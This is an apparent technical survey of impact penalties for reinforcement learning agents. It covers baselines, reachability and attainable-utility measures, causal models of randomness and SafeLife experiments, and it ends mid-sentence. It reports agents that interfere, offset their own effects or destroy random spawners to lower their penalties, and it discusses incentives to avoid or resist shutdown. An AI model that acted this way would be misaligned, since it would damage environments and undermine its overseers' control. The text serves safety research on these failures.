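# Defining side effects and interference when the environment is random

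## Impact penalties, baselines and causal models

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. The designer writes a reward for the task, and over many trials the agent settles on behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The agent gives no weight to anything the reward leaves out. If a robot is rewarded only for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot breaks the vase. The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change that the agent causes and that its task did not require.

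Nobody can list everything in a house that an AI should leave as it is, so a designer can't write a separate penalty for every kind of damage, such as breaking vases or scratching the floor. An *impact penalty* instead uses a single term that reduces reward in proportion to how far the world has moved from a reference point, called the *baseline*. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the idea as U = u − μR, where u measures success at the task, R measures impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. Their baseline was the world in which the AI never got switched on. To give that world a nonzero probability, they imagined the starting signal running down a wire through an unstable gas that might block it.

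Their baseline was a probability distribution over possible worlds. Later authors mostly worked in small models where the baseline is one definite state, and the standard definitions come from that work. Those definitions are clear as long as nothing in the environment happens by chance. When the environment is random, it is not obvious what "the baseline" refers to, so the meaning of "side effect" is also unclear.

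### States, actions and the penalised reward

The usual model of an agent's environment is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to each possible next state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. At each time step t the agent sees the state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ). Its *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards count for less because a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward.

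Work on side effects adds a special action, the *no-op*, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

In this setting Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent the following reward at every step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, β sets the weight of the penalty, and d is the *deviation measure*, which turns the gap between the actual state and the baseline state into a number. The designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately.

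Subtracting a penalty is less restrictive than forbidding changes outright, as Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with the example of making an omelette. A robot cannot make one without breaking eggs, so a rule against irreversible changes would stop it from cooking at all. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. The formula has no separate test of which changes the task required, so a badly chosen β can permit unnecessary damage or prevent necessary changes.

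### What to compare with

The simplest choice is the *starting-state baseline*, which compares the present state with s₀, the state in which the agent began. This works when only the agent changes the environment. Otherwise, the penalty also counts changes the agent had no part in, such as clocks ticking or people eating lunch.

The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would have reached by time t if the agent had taken the no-op at every step from the beginning. Krakovna and colleagues write it as sₜ⁽⁰⁾, where the superscript is the time step from which the agent does nothing.

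The *stepwise inaction baseline*, sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, keeps the agent's actual history up to the last step and replaces only the last action with the no-op. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduces it and points out that each baseline assumes something about how the world came to be in good order. The starting-state baseline assumes that people had arranged things well before the agent arrived. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange things well if left alone. The stepwise baseline assumes that those processes, including other people, keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does.

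Doing nothing is one example of a *baseline policy*, the default course of action that generates the baseline. It is easy to specify in a toy world with a no-op action but much harder elsewhere. Victoria Krakovna said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that in the real world "doing nothing is not so well defined". It can also be dangerous. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash at almost any moment. An impact penalty that uses the crash as its baseline would not penalize the agent for spilling coffee over the seats.

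Researchers disagree about what follows from this. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, hold that the baseline should represent a safe policy. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, say that it should represent what happens by default, good or bad, because it is meant to filter out outcomes that the agent did not cause. The second view seems right for defining side effects. A safe baseline would help make the agent safe, but it would no longer separate what the agent causes from everything else. Still, the car example shows that a default can be so bad that comparing outcomes with it is of little use.

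### How to measure the gap

One deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ]

where E stands for the average over chance, N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor for travel time. If y is close, R is near 1, and if the agent can never get there, R is 0. With γᵣ = 1, travel time stops mattering and R is the highest probability with which the agent can reach y at all. The *unreachability* measure is then 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the actual state and s′ the baseline. Its weakness is that it reaches its maximum of 1 at the first irreversible act. An agent that has broken one vase pays the same as an agent that has broken a hundred, so after the first vase the other ninety-nine are free.

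*Relative reachability* repairs this by looking at all states and not only at the baseline state:

RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. The formula gives the average, over all states, of how much harder each state is to reach than it would have been from the baseline. States that are easier to reach count as zero.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a room containing two vases, which has four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The baseline is "both intact", and γᵣ = 1. The agent can reach all four states from the baseline. After it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach "both intact" or "only the second broken", so the penalty is 2/4, or one half. If it also breaks the second, it can reach only its current state, and the penalty rises to three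 quarters. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in both cases.

*Attainable utility* generalises the same idea. Some things matter about a state besides which other states one can reach from it, so Turner and colleagues consider a collection of n auxiliary reward functions and ask how well the agent could do on each. In the notation above,

AU(s; s′) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|

where Vᵢ(s) is the highest value the agent could attain from s if its goal were the i-th reward function. The auxiliary functions need not resemble anything the designer has in mind. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, and in one of their test worlds five of them were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. Their reasoning is that a broken vase gets in the way of every goal that involves vases, including the goals nobody thought to write down.

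Because the measure takes the absolute value of the difference, it penalizes gains as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this so that an agent would be penalized for avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to somebody shutting the agent down, an agent that avoids the shutdown keeps more abilities than it would have had by default, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize it. The drawback is that the measure also penalizes changes that everybody would welcome. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the measure from values to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the weight of the penalty while the system runs, to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

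### Sushi, vases and two kinds of misbehaviour

An impact penalty can itself cause bad behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues built two small grid worlds to elicit the two kinds that depend on the baseline.

The first world is a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. After each of the agent's actions, the belt carries a dish one square to the right, and a customer eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal square. It can take a route that leaves the sushi alone or an equally short route that knocks the dish off the belt. Under the starting-state baseline, the agent gets more reward for the second route, because eating the sushi is an irreversible change that is penalized, and knocking the dish off the belt prevents it. This is *interference*, which means departing from the baseline policy for a purpose other than the task. Formally, an incentive to interfere exists when,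 with the task reward removed, some other policy gets more reward than the baseline policy. The inaction baseline removes this incentive because the customer would also eat the sushi if the agent did nothing.

In the second world, a vase is on the belt and will break when it falls off the end. The agent earns a reward for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline, the agent takes the vase off, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. It does this because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase differs from the baseline and the agent is penalized at every step until it breaks. Undoing one's own effects to return to the baseline is called *offsetting*. The stepwise baseline prevents it because, once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent has no further penalty to avoid.

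The experiments mostly supported this. Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents with each combination of baseline and deviation measure, tuned β separately for each combination, and scored the resulting behaviour from 0 (bad) to 1 (desired).

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Interferes, with relative reachability and attainable utility | Behaves well |
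| Inaction | Behaves well | Offsets, with five of eight measures |
| Stepwise inaction | Behaves well | Behaves well |

There were exceptions under both baselines. With unreachability and the starting-state baseline, the agent left the sushi alone, but only because it could never get back to the starting state in that world, so the penalty stayed at its maximum and had no influence on its behavior. With the inaction baseline, the two measures that avoided offsetting ignore reversible changes altogether, so they did not penalize lifting the vase off the belt. One further measure gave mixed results. Turner and colleagues ran similar tests with agents that plan ahead using a perfect model of the world, and found the same pattern. With a starting-state baseline, the agent blocked a moving pallet that had nothing to do with its task, and with an inaction baseline, it put the rescued vase back.

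On these results the stepwise baseline looks best. Krakovna and colleagues, who had adopted it from Turner and colleagues in a 2019 revision of their paper, recommended it, but their 2020 paper withdrew the recommendation. An agent should sometimes offset its own effects, for example by closing the front door it had to open on the way to the shops, and the stepwise baseline doesn't reward this when the harm from the open door comes later. Krakovna now attributes the failure in the example of the vase on the belt to the task reward, which rewards the rescue once when it should reward every moment in which the vase is whole. Lindner and colleagues reply that an agent with such a reward would keep collecting it after finishing the job, which gives the agent a reason to resist being shut down. They consider the problem of offsetting unsolved.

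### Where a single baseline state runs out

In both restaurants, the belt always moves one square after every action, so doing nothing would lead to exactly one state. The formulas above require a single such state. The program that tracked reachability in the sushi and vase experiments assumed a deterministic environment, as does the 2020 paper's proof that its method gives no incentive to interfere.

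Lindner and colleagues describe the baseline as a state but define it as T(sₜ | s₀, inaction), where T is a probability distribution over states. Their deviation measure, d, compares one state with another. There is no conflict if T puts all its weight on one state. But if a vase breaks in some runs and survives in others, someone has to choose among several candidates for what to put into d. Distinguishing these candidates requires a model that separates chance from everything else.

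### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* puts all the randomness in background variables and computes every other variable with a deterministic function. The definition goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives it in four parts: the variables inside the model, V; the background variables, U, or *noise*, which come from outside and which nobody in the model controls; a function for each variable in V that computes its value from its causes and its share of the noise; and a probability distribution P(U) over the noise.

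Their example of a small clinic shows how the parts work together. The noise U is a patient's age, rescaled to be uniform between 0 and 1. The treatment X is either 0 or 1, and a patient recovers if U < 0.4 − ΔX, where Δ is a fixed number, set here to 0.1. The doctor gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients (U ≥ 0.8) and treatment 1 to the rest. An observer who doesn't intervene will see that nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do.

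An *intervention*, written do(X = 0), replaces the doctor's rule with X = 0 and leaves the recovery function and the distribution of ages unchanged. Everybody now gets treatment 0, and 40% recover. Under do(X = 1), 30% recover. Treatment 0 is better, and it looked worse only because the doctor reserved it for patients too old to recover on either treatment. An intervention can also replace the doctor's rule with a different rule instead of a constant. In an MDP, swapping one policy for another is an intervention of this kind.

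A *counterfactual* is about a particular case. Suppose the clinic gave everybody treatment 1, and one patient, Anna, did not recover. Working out whether she would have recovered on treatment 0 takes three steps.

1. *Abduction*: infer the noise from what happened. Anna did not recover on treatment 1, so her U is at least 0.3.
2. *Action*: change the treatment to X = 0.
3. *Prediction*: recompute the outcome with the inferred noise. On treatment 0 Anna recovers if her U is below 0.4, so it would have to lie between 0.3 and 0.4. That covers one seventh of the range she could be in, which makes her chance about 14%.

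For Ben, who did recover on treatment 1, the same steps show that he would certainly have recovered under X = 0, because his U is below 0.3 and therefore below 0.4. The intervention do(X = 0) gives a 40% chance of recovery for either of them because it doesn't use their observed outcomes. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) states the general rule that omitting the abduction step leaves an interventional calculation.

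Averaging the counterfactual answers across patients gives the interventional answer. Thirty per cent of patients are like Ben and seventy per cent are like Anna, so the average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.4, the interventional figure. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) prove in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* that averaging counterfactual answers over everything one might have observed always recovers the interventional distribution. The averaging removes the link between each patient's actual outcome and the outcome that the same patient would have had otherwise.

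An MDP fits into the same form. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, write each transition as

Sₜ₊₁ = g(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ)

with a fixed function g and fresh noise Uₜ at every step. If a vase breaks with probability 10%, for instance, one can draw Uₜ evenly between 0 and 1 and let g return "broken" whenever the draw falls below 0.1. Buesing and colleagues show that such a rewriting always exists, even when the agent sees only part of the state. It adds something that the original MDP lacks. Transition probabilities are enough for predicting and for planning, but as Tsirtsis and colleagues point out, they do not determine what would have happened in a given run had the agent acted differently.

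Programmers know the noise as the random seed, the number that fixes all the "random" draws in a simulation so that anyone can rerun it and get the same result. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also calls the inferred noise a seed in the prediction step, where it is used to run the altered model. Hardt and Recht also warn that counterfactual answers depend heavily on the details of the model, including exactly how the noise enters it. Different functions g can produce the same transition probabilities but give different counterfactual answers.

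Research on self-driving cars illustrates the difference. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to predict, from a video of a drive, what would have happened if the car had acted differently, for example by turning left. The first uses only the opening of the video and the new action, and produces a plausible continuation with plausible traffic. The second also uses the rest of the video, and keeps the traffic that was actually there.

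### Three baselines for a random world

Let u be the noise across all steps of a run, and let Fₜ(π, u) be the state at time t when the agent starts in s₀, follows policy π, and the noise is u. Let π′ be the baseline policy, such as always taking the no-op. We can compare the actual state, Fₜ(π, u), with three natural alternatives.

The *interventional baseline* is the distribution of Fₜ(π′, U) when U is drawn from P(U). It describes everything that could have happened under inaction and how likely each outcome was. It is the same in every run because it does not depend on the noise that actually occurred. Armstrong and Levinstein used a baseline close to this, but they conditioned on the AI being off instead of intervening to turn it off. They noted in passing that a causal or counterfactual version might be preferable.

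The *counterfactual baseline* is the single state Fₜ(π′, u) that would have occurred this time under π′, given the same u as in the actual run. Krakovna and colleagues suggested it in an appendix to their 2020 paper as "conditioning on the random seed", but said it was unclear how to do this outside a simulator. When the seed is unknown, one has to infer u from the evidence, a step called abduction. If the evidence is consistent with several values of u, the baseline is again a distribution, though narrower than the interventional baseline whenever the evidence is informative about the relevant parts of u.

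The *independently sampled baseline* is a single state Fₜ(π′, ũ), where ũ is a fresh draw of the noise, independent of u. Like the counterfactual baseline, it can be passed directly to d, but it doesn't share the actual run's noise. A program can use this baseline without anyone having chosen it. The algorithm in the 2020 paper steps a reference agent alongside the real one and samples the reference agent's next state separately. This makes no difference in a deterministic environment, but produces an independent sample in a random one.

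If there is no chance in the environment, u has no effect on F, and all three reduce to the ordinary inaction baseline.

### The visitor and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues used a simple example in that appendix. An agent with no task is in a room with a vase, and its baseline policy is to stay where it is. A visitor walks in and, in 10% of runs, knocks the vase over.

As a structural causal model, the room needs two noise variables. Let U₁ be 1 if the visitor would knock the vase over when nobody steps in, and 0 otherwise, with P(U₁ = 1) = 0.1. Let U₂ be a random device that belongs to the agent, independent of the visitor, which also comes up 1 with probability 0.1. Three policies are of interest:

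- *Do nothing.* The agent stays put, and the vase breaks exactly when U₁ = 1.
- *Guard.* The agent stops the visitor in every run, and the vase never breaks.
- *Swap.* The agent stops the visitor in every run and then consults its own device, breaking the vase itself exactly when U₂ = 1.

The two noise variables have four combinations, and together with the policy they settle the fate of the vase.

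| U₁ (visitor) | U₂ (agent's device) | Probability | Do nothing | Guard | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.81 | intact | intact | intact |
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 | intact | intact | broken |
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 | broken | intact | intact |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | broken | intact | broken |

A simple deviation measure is enough to compare two single states. It equals 1 if the vase is broken in one state and intact in the other, and 0 otherwise.

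In this room, Krakovna and colleagues want a penalty to deter the agent from interfering in the 10% of runs where the visitor is going to knock the vase over, and from breaking the vase in the other 90%. Guard does the first of these things, and Swap does both, since it stops the visitor every time and sometimes breaks a vase that the visitor would have left standing.

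## Baselines that mistake chance for the agent's doing

The starting-state baseline made the agent interfere with a predictable change on the sushi belt, and in the room with the visitor it makes the agent interfere with a random one. The vase is whole when the agent arrives, so the agent receives a penalty of 1 if the vase ends up broken and 0 if it survives. The average penalty is therefore 0.1 for doing nothing and 0 for Guard, which gives the agent an incentive to interfere.

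The problem is mild with one visitor. When random events keep happening, the baseline penalizes the agent for each one, and the agent may be able to minimize its penalty by destroying whatever produces them. Trained agents did this in one well-known experiment.

### Random generators in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces SafeLife, a family of test levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only if it has two or three live neighbours. SafeLife adds an agent that walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it, and *spawners*, which create live neighbours at random at every step. On a board without a spawner, the starting position and the agent's moves determine everything that follows.

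The yellow patterns that grow from a spawner are robust. If the agent walks through one, new growth soon covers the gap. Green patterns are fragile and do not grow back. Neither colour counts towards the agent's reward. In the "prune" task, the agent earns one point for each red cell it removes, and in the "append" task it earns three points for each live cell it adds to a marked square. Reaching the exit earns one more point.

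Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a policy in small steps. They generated the training levels randomly, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a board. Each task had 100 fixed test levels, and the agent played each level 10 times, with a limit of 1,000 steps.

Some agents also trained with an impact penalty that used the starting-state baseline. They lost λ points whenever a cell left its starting state and regained λ points whenever one returned to it. The agent's own cell and the goal cells were exempt. Wainwright and Eckersley chose this penalty partly because it needs no simulation of the environment, and they expected it to do badly on changing boards. At λ = 0.5, the agent loses as many points for ten new yellow cells as it earns for removing five red cells.

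On boards without spawners, the penalty helped a little. In the prune task, raising λ from 0 to 1 cut the damage to green patterns from 0.27 to 0.19 of the possible maximum, while the share of available points that the agent collected fell from 0.76 to 0.70. The same task on boards with spawners gave these results:

| Penalty λ | Share of points | Steps taken | Green disruption | Yellow disruption |
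|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 ± 0.23 | 131 ± 229 | 0.28 ± 0.22 | 0.09 ± 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 ± 0.34 | 988 ± 97 | 0.23 ± 0.22 | 0.91 ± 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 ± 0.36 | 998 ± 40 | 0.10 ± 0.18 | 0.87 ± 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 ± 0.06 | 1001 ± 0 | 0.01 ± 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.13 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. The disruption scores compare the distribution of boards after the agent's run with the distribution that arises when nobody acts. The scores are computed from a limited sample, so even an agent that never touches a yellow cell scores about 0.1 for yellow disruption.

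Agents without a penalty therefore left the yellow patterns alone, while agents with λ = 0.5 destroyed nearly all of them. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that the penalty gave the agent a reason to destroy newly generated patterns, because doing so brought the board closer to its starting state, and that such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them create anything. Partnership on AI's *Introducing SafeLife*, a blog post that accompanied the release, describes a recorded run in which an agent with a small penalty destroys the spawners before turning to the red cells. The size of the score fits that account, because the score covers 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, which is long enough for a surviving spawner to fill the board again.

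The penalty also slowed the agents. At λ = 0.5 they collected almost as many points as before but took 988 steps instead of 131. They trained on an endless series of levels, so leaving one meant entering another with working spawners and new penalties. Wainwright and Eckersley report that these early penalties discouraged agents from starting new levels.

Yellow disruption is back to 0.11 in the last row of the table, but this is not evidence that a strong penalty stops agents from interfering. These agents collected 1% of the points and hardly touched the green patterns either, doing almost nothing for a thousand steps. A higher λ increases the penalty for leaving a spawner working, so the best policy under the penalty should still include destroying it. The more likely explanation for the inactivity is that training failed. Wainwright and Eckersley observe that on boards with spawners the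 penalty arrives seemingly at random and drowns out the reward for the task.

In the append task, yellow disruption stayed at 0.09 and 0.10 for λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and rose only to 0.27 at λ = 1.5, by which point the agents had almost stopped scoring. Agents had an incentive to destroy spawners in both tasks, but acted on it much more readily in the prune task, perhaps because that task already required them to remove cells. In a third task, the agent only had to find the exit, past random and oscillating patterns. A penalty of λ = 0.1 cut the share of completed levels from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to green cells.

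### Later results on SafeLife

The most direct follow-up replaced the starting state with the stepwise inaction baseline. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility to SafeLife using a single auxiliary reward function. To get one, they let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into one number, which then served as the auxiliary reward. At each step the agent paid in proportion to

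|Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)|

where Q(s, a) is the auxiliary reward the agent can expect in the long run if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards.

On append levels with spawners, this agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent with no penalty and caused 39% of that agent's side effects. Turner and colleagues also trained agents with a starting-state penalty like the one in the original experiment. On levels with spawners, those agents usually earned nothing and wandered erratically. On two of the three kinds of level without spawners, they caused fewer side effects than the attainable-utility agents but earned less reward.

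These results show that an agent can learn its task among random events when it is not penalized for natural change. They don't show whether the agent also spared the spawners, because the side-effect score counted only green cells. This matters because, in the table above, damage to green cells fell at λ = 0.5 while the yellow patterns disappeared. Turner and colleagues also ran their test with spawners on the append task, where the original agents had mostly left the yellow patterns alone. They tested the agents on the same levels used for training.

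In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) removed the penalty from the task agent's reward. They trained a second, "safe" agent on SafeLife's step-by-step impact signal alone, then trained the task agent to stay close to the safe agent's choice of actions. On prune levels with spawners, an agent with the ordinary penalty had few side effects but failed the task, while all the SARL agents learned it. SARL agents whose safe agent had trained only on append levels without spawners did about as well as those whose safe agent had trained with spawners. This is a practical way around the noise, because the safe agent can learn caution in levels where no change happens by chance. The baseline is no better, though, because the impact signal stays the same. Miret and colleagues report one side-effect score per task, without a separate figure for yellow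 patterns.

Later theoretical work has partly moved back to smaller environments. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) explains that it needs exact solutions and that SafeLife is far too large for the programs that compute them.

### Comparing with a separate run

One fix is to replace the starting-state baseline with a simulation of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. If the simulator draws its own random numbers, the baseline is sampled independently of the actual run. This removes the penalty for predictable changes, which happen in both runs, but still penalizes the agent for differences due to chance.

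In the visitor's room, the baseline vase breaks with probability 0.1, whatever the agent does. If the agent does nothing, the real vase also breaks with probability 0.1, independently of the baseline vase. The two differ when one breaks and the other survives, so the expected penalty is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

If the agent guards the vase, the real vase always survives. The outcome then differs from the baseline only when the baseline vase breaks, so the average penalty is 0.10.

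The deviation measure penalizes the agent even when its vase survives and the baseline's vase breaks. If the measure penalized only losses, where the agent's vase breaks and the baseline's stays intact, doing nothing would still have an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while guarding the vase would have a penalty of 0.

| Policy | Chance that the real vase breaks | Penalty for any mismatch | Penalty for losses only |
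|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Guard | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Swap | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Under both measures, the agent gets a lower penalty if it stops the visitor. Swap gets the same penalty as doing nothing, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to leave the vase alone rather than replace the visitor's accidents with its own. Relative reachability follows the same pattern as the last column. With two states and no discounting, each figure is half as large, because an intact vase can still become a broken one but not the other way round.

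With the mismatch measure, guarding the vase reduces the agent's penalty by 0.08β, where β is the penalty's weight. The agent will guard the vase whenever doing so reduces its task reward by less than 0.08β. In a building with a hundred such rooms, guarding the vase in every room reduces the penalty by 8β. The agent gains more from suppressing chance in environments that have more of it.

### Why less randomness means a smaller penalty

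The same thing happens with quantities other than vases. Let the outcome be a number X, such as the temperature of a room, and let Y be the baseline, drawn independently. If the penalty is the squared difference between them, its expected value is

E[(X − Y)²] = Var(X) + Var(Y) + (E[X] − E[Y])²

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity fluctuates. An agent that does nothing leaves X with the same distribution as Y, so the last term vanishes and the agent pays 2·Var(Y). It can't do anything about the fluctuations of the baseline, but it can hold the real temperature steady at its usual average. Then Var(X) is zero and the penalty falls by half.

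For any deviation measure d, let c(x) be the expected penalty for ending in state x, averaged over the baseline's possible states. An agent that does nothing ends up in a random state, so its expected penalty is the average of c over the states that could arise under inaction. An agent that can always steer the world into the state with the lowest c receives that minimum penalty, which is never higher than the average. The two are equal only if c is the same for every state that could arise under inaction. Otherwise, an agent with enough control has an incentive to interfere.

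Interference can also be destructive. Suppose the visitor is so clumsy that the vase breaks in 90% of runs. Under the mismatch measure, the penalty for doing nothing is still 0.18, but the penalty for guarding the vase is now 0.90. Smashing the vase every time has the lowest penalty, 0.10, because it makes the likely outcome certain. If the vase breaks in exactly half of all runs, every policy has a penalty of 0.5, so the agent has no incentive to interfere. Penalizing only losses removes the incentive to smash the vase, but the agent can still reduce its penalty by guarding it.

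Drawing more reference runs doesn't help either. If an agent does nothing and its outcome is compared with a thousand baseline vases, one at a time, it still receives an average penalty of 0.18, the same as with one. A formula in a review of the field can have the same problem. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) points out that the inaction baseline is in general a random variable, and gives as one possible deviation measure the expected distance between the features of the actual state and those of the baseline. It does not specify how the two random states are paired. If they are independent, the distance stays above zero when the agent does nothing, and the agent can lower it by making the world more predictable.

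Lindner and colleagues describe a related difficulty that pushes agents toward inaction instead. In chaotic environments, a slight disturbance eventually has large effects, so almost any ordinary action moves the world far from what inaction would have produced. An agent with a sizeable penalty for such differences therefore stops acting at all. This argument assumes that doing nothing incurs no penalty. If the baseline is drawn independently, inaction is penalized too, because chance alone makes the outcome differ from the baseline, and the agent has reason to make the environment less random.

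### Which methods draw a separate run

The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues samples its baseline independently, so in a random environment it can give the agent an incentive to suppress randomness. In their earlier sushi and vase experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to obtain the outcomes of doing nothing. If the environment had been random and the model had sampled those outcomes, the baseline would also have been an independent sample.

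The version of attainable utility that Turner and colleagues used on SafeLife avoids the problem. It compares the Q-values of the agent's action and the no-op, both taken from the present state. These values already average over everything that might happen next, so no reference run is needed. As Naiff and Goel note, the baseline is not random. If the agent takes the no-op, the two Q-values are equal and the penalty is zero.

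In the visitor's room, suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 if the vase is intact after the visit. The expected reward is 0.9 if the agent does nothing and 1 if it guards, so guarding gets a penalty of 0.1 and doing nothing gets none. This reverses the order in the table. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also compares Q-values with a stepwise baseline, but counts only decreases in value. Under that rule, guarding and doing nothing both get a penalty of zero, so the penalty neither encourages nor discourages interference.

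The protection comes from averaging before comparing. An attainable-utility penalty that simulated a run of inaction from the start, then compared the values of its final state and the actual state, would produce the 0.18 and 0.10 again. None of the SafeLife agents described here trained with an independently sampled baseline, so the case against such a baseline rests on this arithmetic, not on observed behaviour.

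### When every state is new

Chance causes a separate problem for measures based on reachability. Wainwright and Eckersley note that on boards with spawners, nearly all the states an agent visits are unique. Reachability measures depend on whether the agent can get to an exact state, including the exact arrangement of every random cell.

Suppose that a spawner keeps twenty cells in random motion, and that each step produces a fresh arrangement, with all 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely. To reach a particular board, the agent has to wait for the right arrangement to come up, even if everything else is in place. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the reachability of any particular board is a little under 1 in 10,000, whether or not the agent has done any damage. The unreachability penalty therefore stays close to its maximum of 1 and the relative reachability penalty stays close to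 0, so the agent can learn little from either about what it has done.

Without discounting, the definition still works in principle, because the right arrangement will eventually occur. But an agent that learns reachability from experience won't learn that this arrangement is reachable. The program behind the sushi and vase experiments initially treats all distinct states as unreachable from one another and revises this only for transitions the agent has seen. If almost no state ever recurs, it revises almost nothing. It also stores a value for every pair of states, and Turner and colleagues put the number of states in SafeLife in the billions.

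A coarser description of the board would help, because one could then check whether the agent can still reach some board with the green pattern intact, regardless of the yellow cells. Turner and colleagues' network, which compresses the whole screen into one number, gives a similarly coarse description without anyone choosing what to keep. Designers who choose the features themselves must decide in advance which differences between states matter, and an impact penalty was supposed to spare them much of that work.

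## Comparing whole distributions of outcomes

An independently sampled baseline penalizes an agent for chance because it compares one random outcome with another. A designer can avoid this by working out how likely each outcome is if the agent acts and if it does not, then penalizing the agent for the difference between the two sets of probabilities. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed several penalties of this form.

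### Worlds with the AI on and off

Let X be the event that the starting signal gets through the gas and turns the AI on, and ¬X the event that the gas blocks it. The aim is for the future given X to resemble the future given ¬X. The two futures never match atom by atom, because small differences in particle positions grow over time and a complete description of a world includes whether it contains a running AI. Any completely described world therefore has probability zero given at least one of X and ¬X.

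Armstrong and Levinstein's answer is *coarse-graining*, which means describing each world by a long list of variables and treating two worlds as the same if they agree on the whole list. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. To constrain a superintelligent AI, they think the list would need millions of entries, if not billions. With V for the list of values, one of their penalties is

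R = max over v of |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X)|

Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only estimates R. The list should be varied enough that the AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of the variables, but none of them may depend too directly on whether the AI is running. This rules out the AI's own electricity consumption, but the whole county's consumption is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

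Taking the maximum change in probability is a poor way to combine so many variables. Suppose there are only 30 independent variables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each of the 2³⁰ combinations has a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI always sets one variable to 1, half of the combinations become twice as likely and the other half become impossible, but no probability changes by more than about one in a billion. The AI would have to fix 24 of the 30 variables before R passed 0.01. Armstrong and Levinstein expected a longer list to make the AI harder to outwit, but with this formula a longer list also makes the AI's control over any few variables harder to detect.

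Adding up the changes works better. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X)| over all v, and it equals the largest change in the probability of any event the variables can describe. In the example it is 0.5, because the probability that this variable is 1 rises from 50% to 100%. *The mathematics of reduced impact help needed*, an earlier blog post that uses the same kind of wire, adds up the differences in this way. Armstrong and Levinstein mention "softer" versions of the maximum that could work, but don't develop one.

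They also consider defining impact by how easily somebody could detect the AI's existence later. If no trace remains of a person who may have lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. To make this precise, they take the events g in some slice of the future, perhaps fifty years ahead, and want

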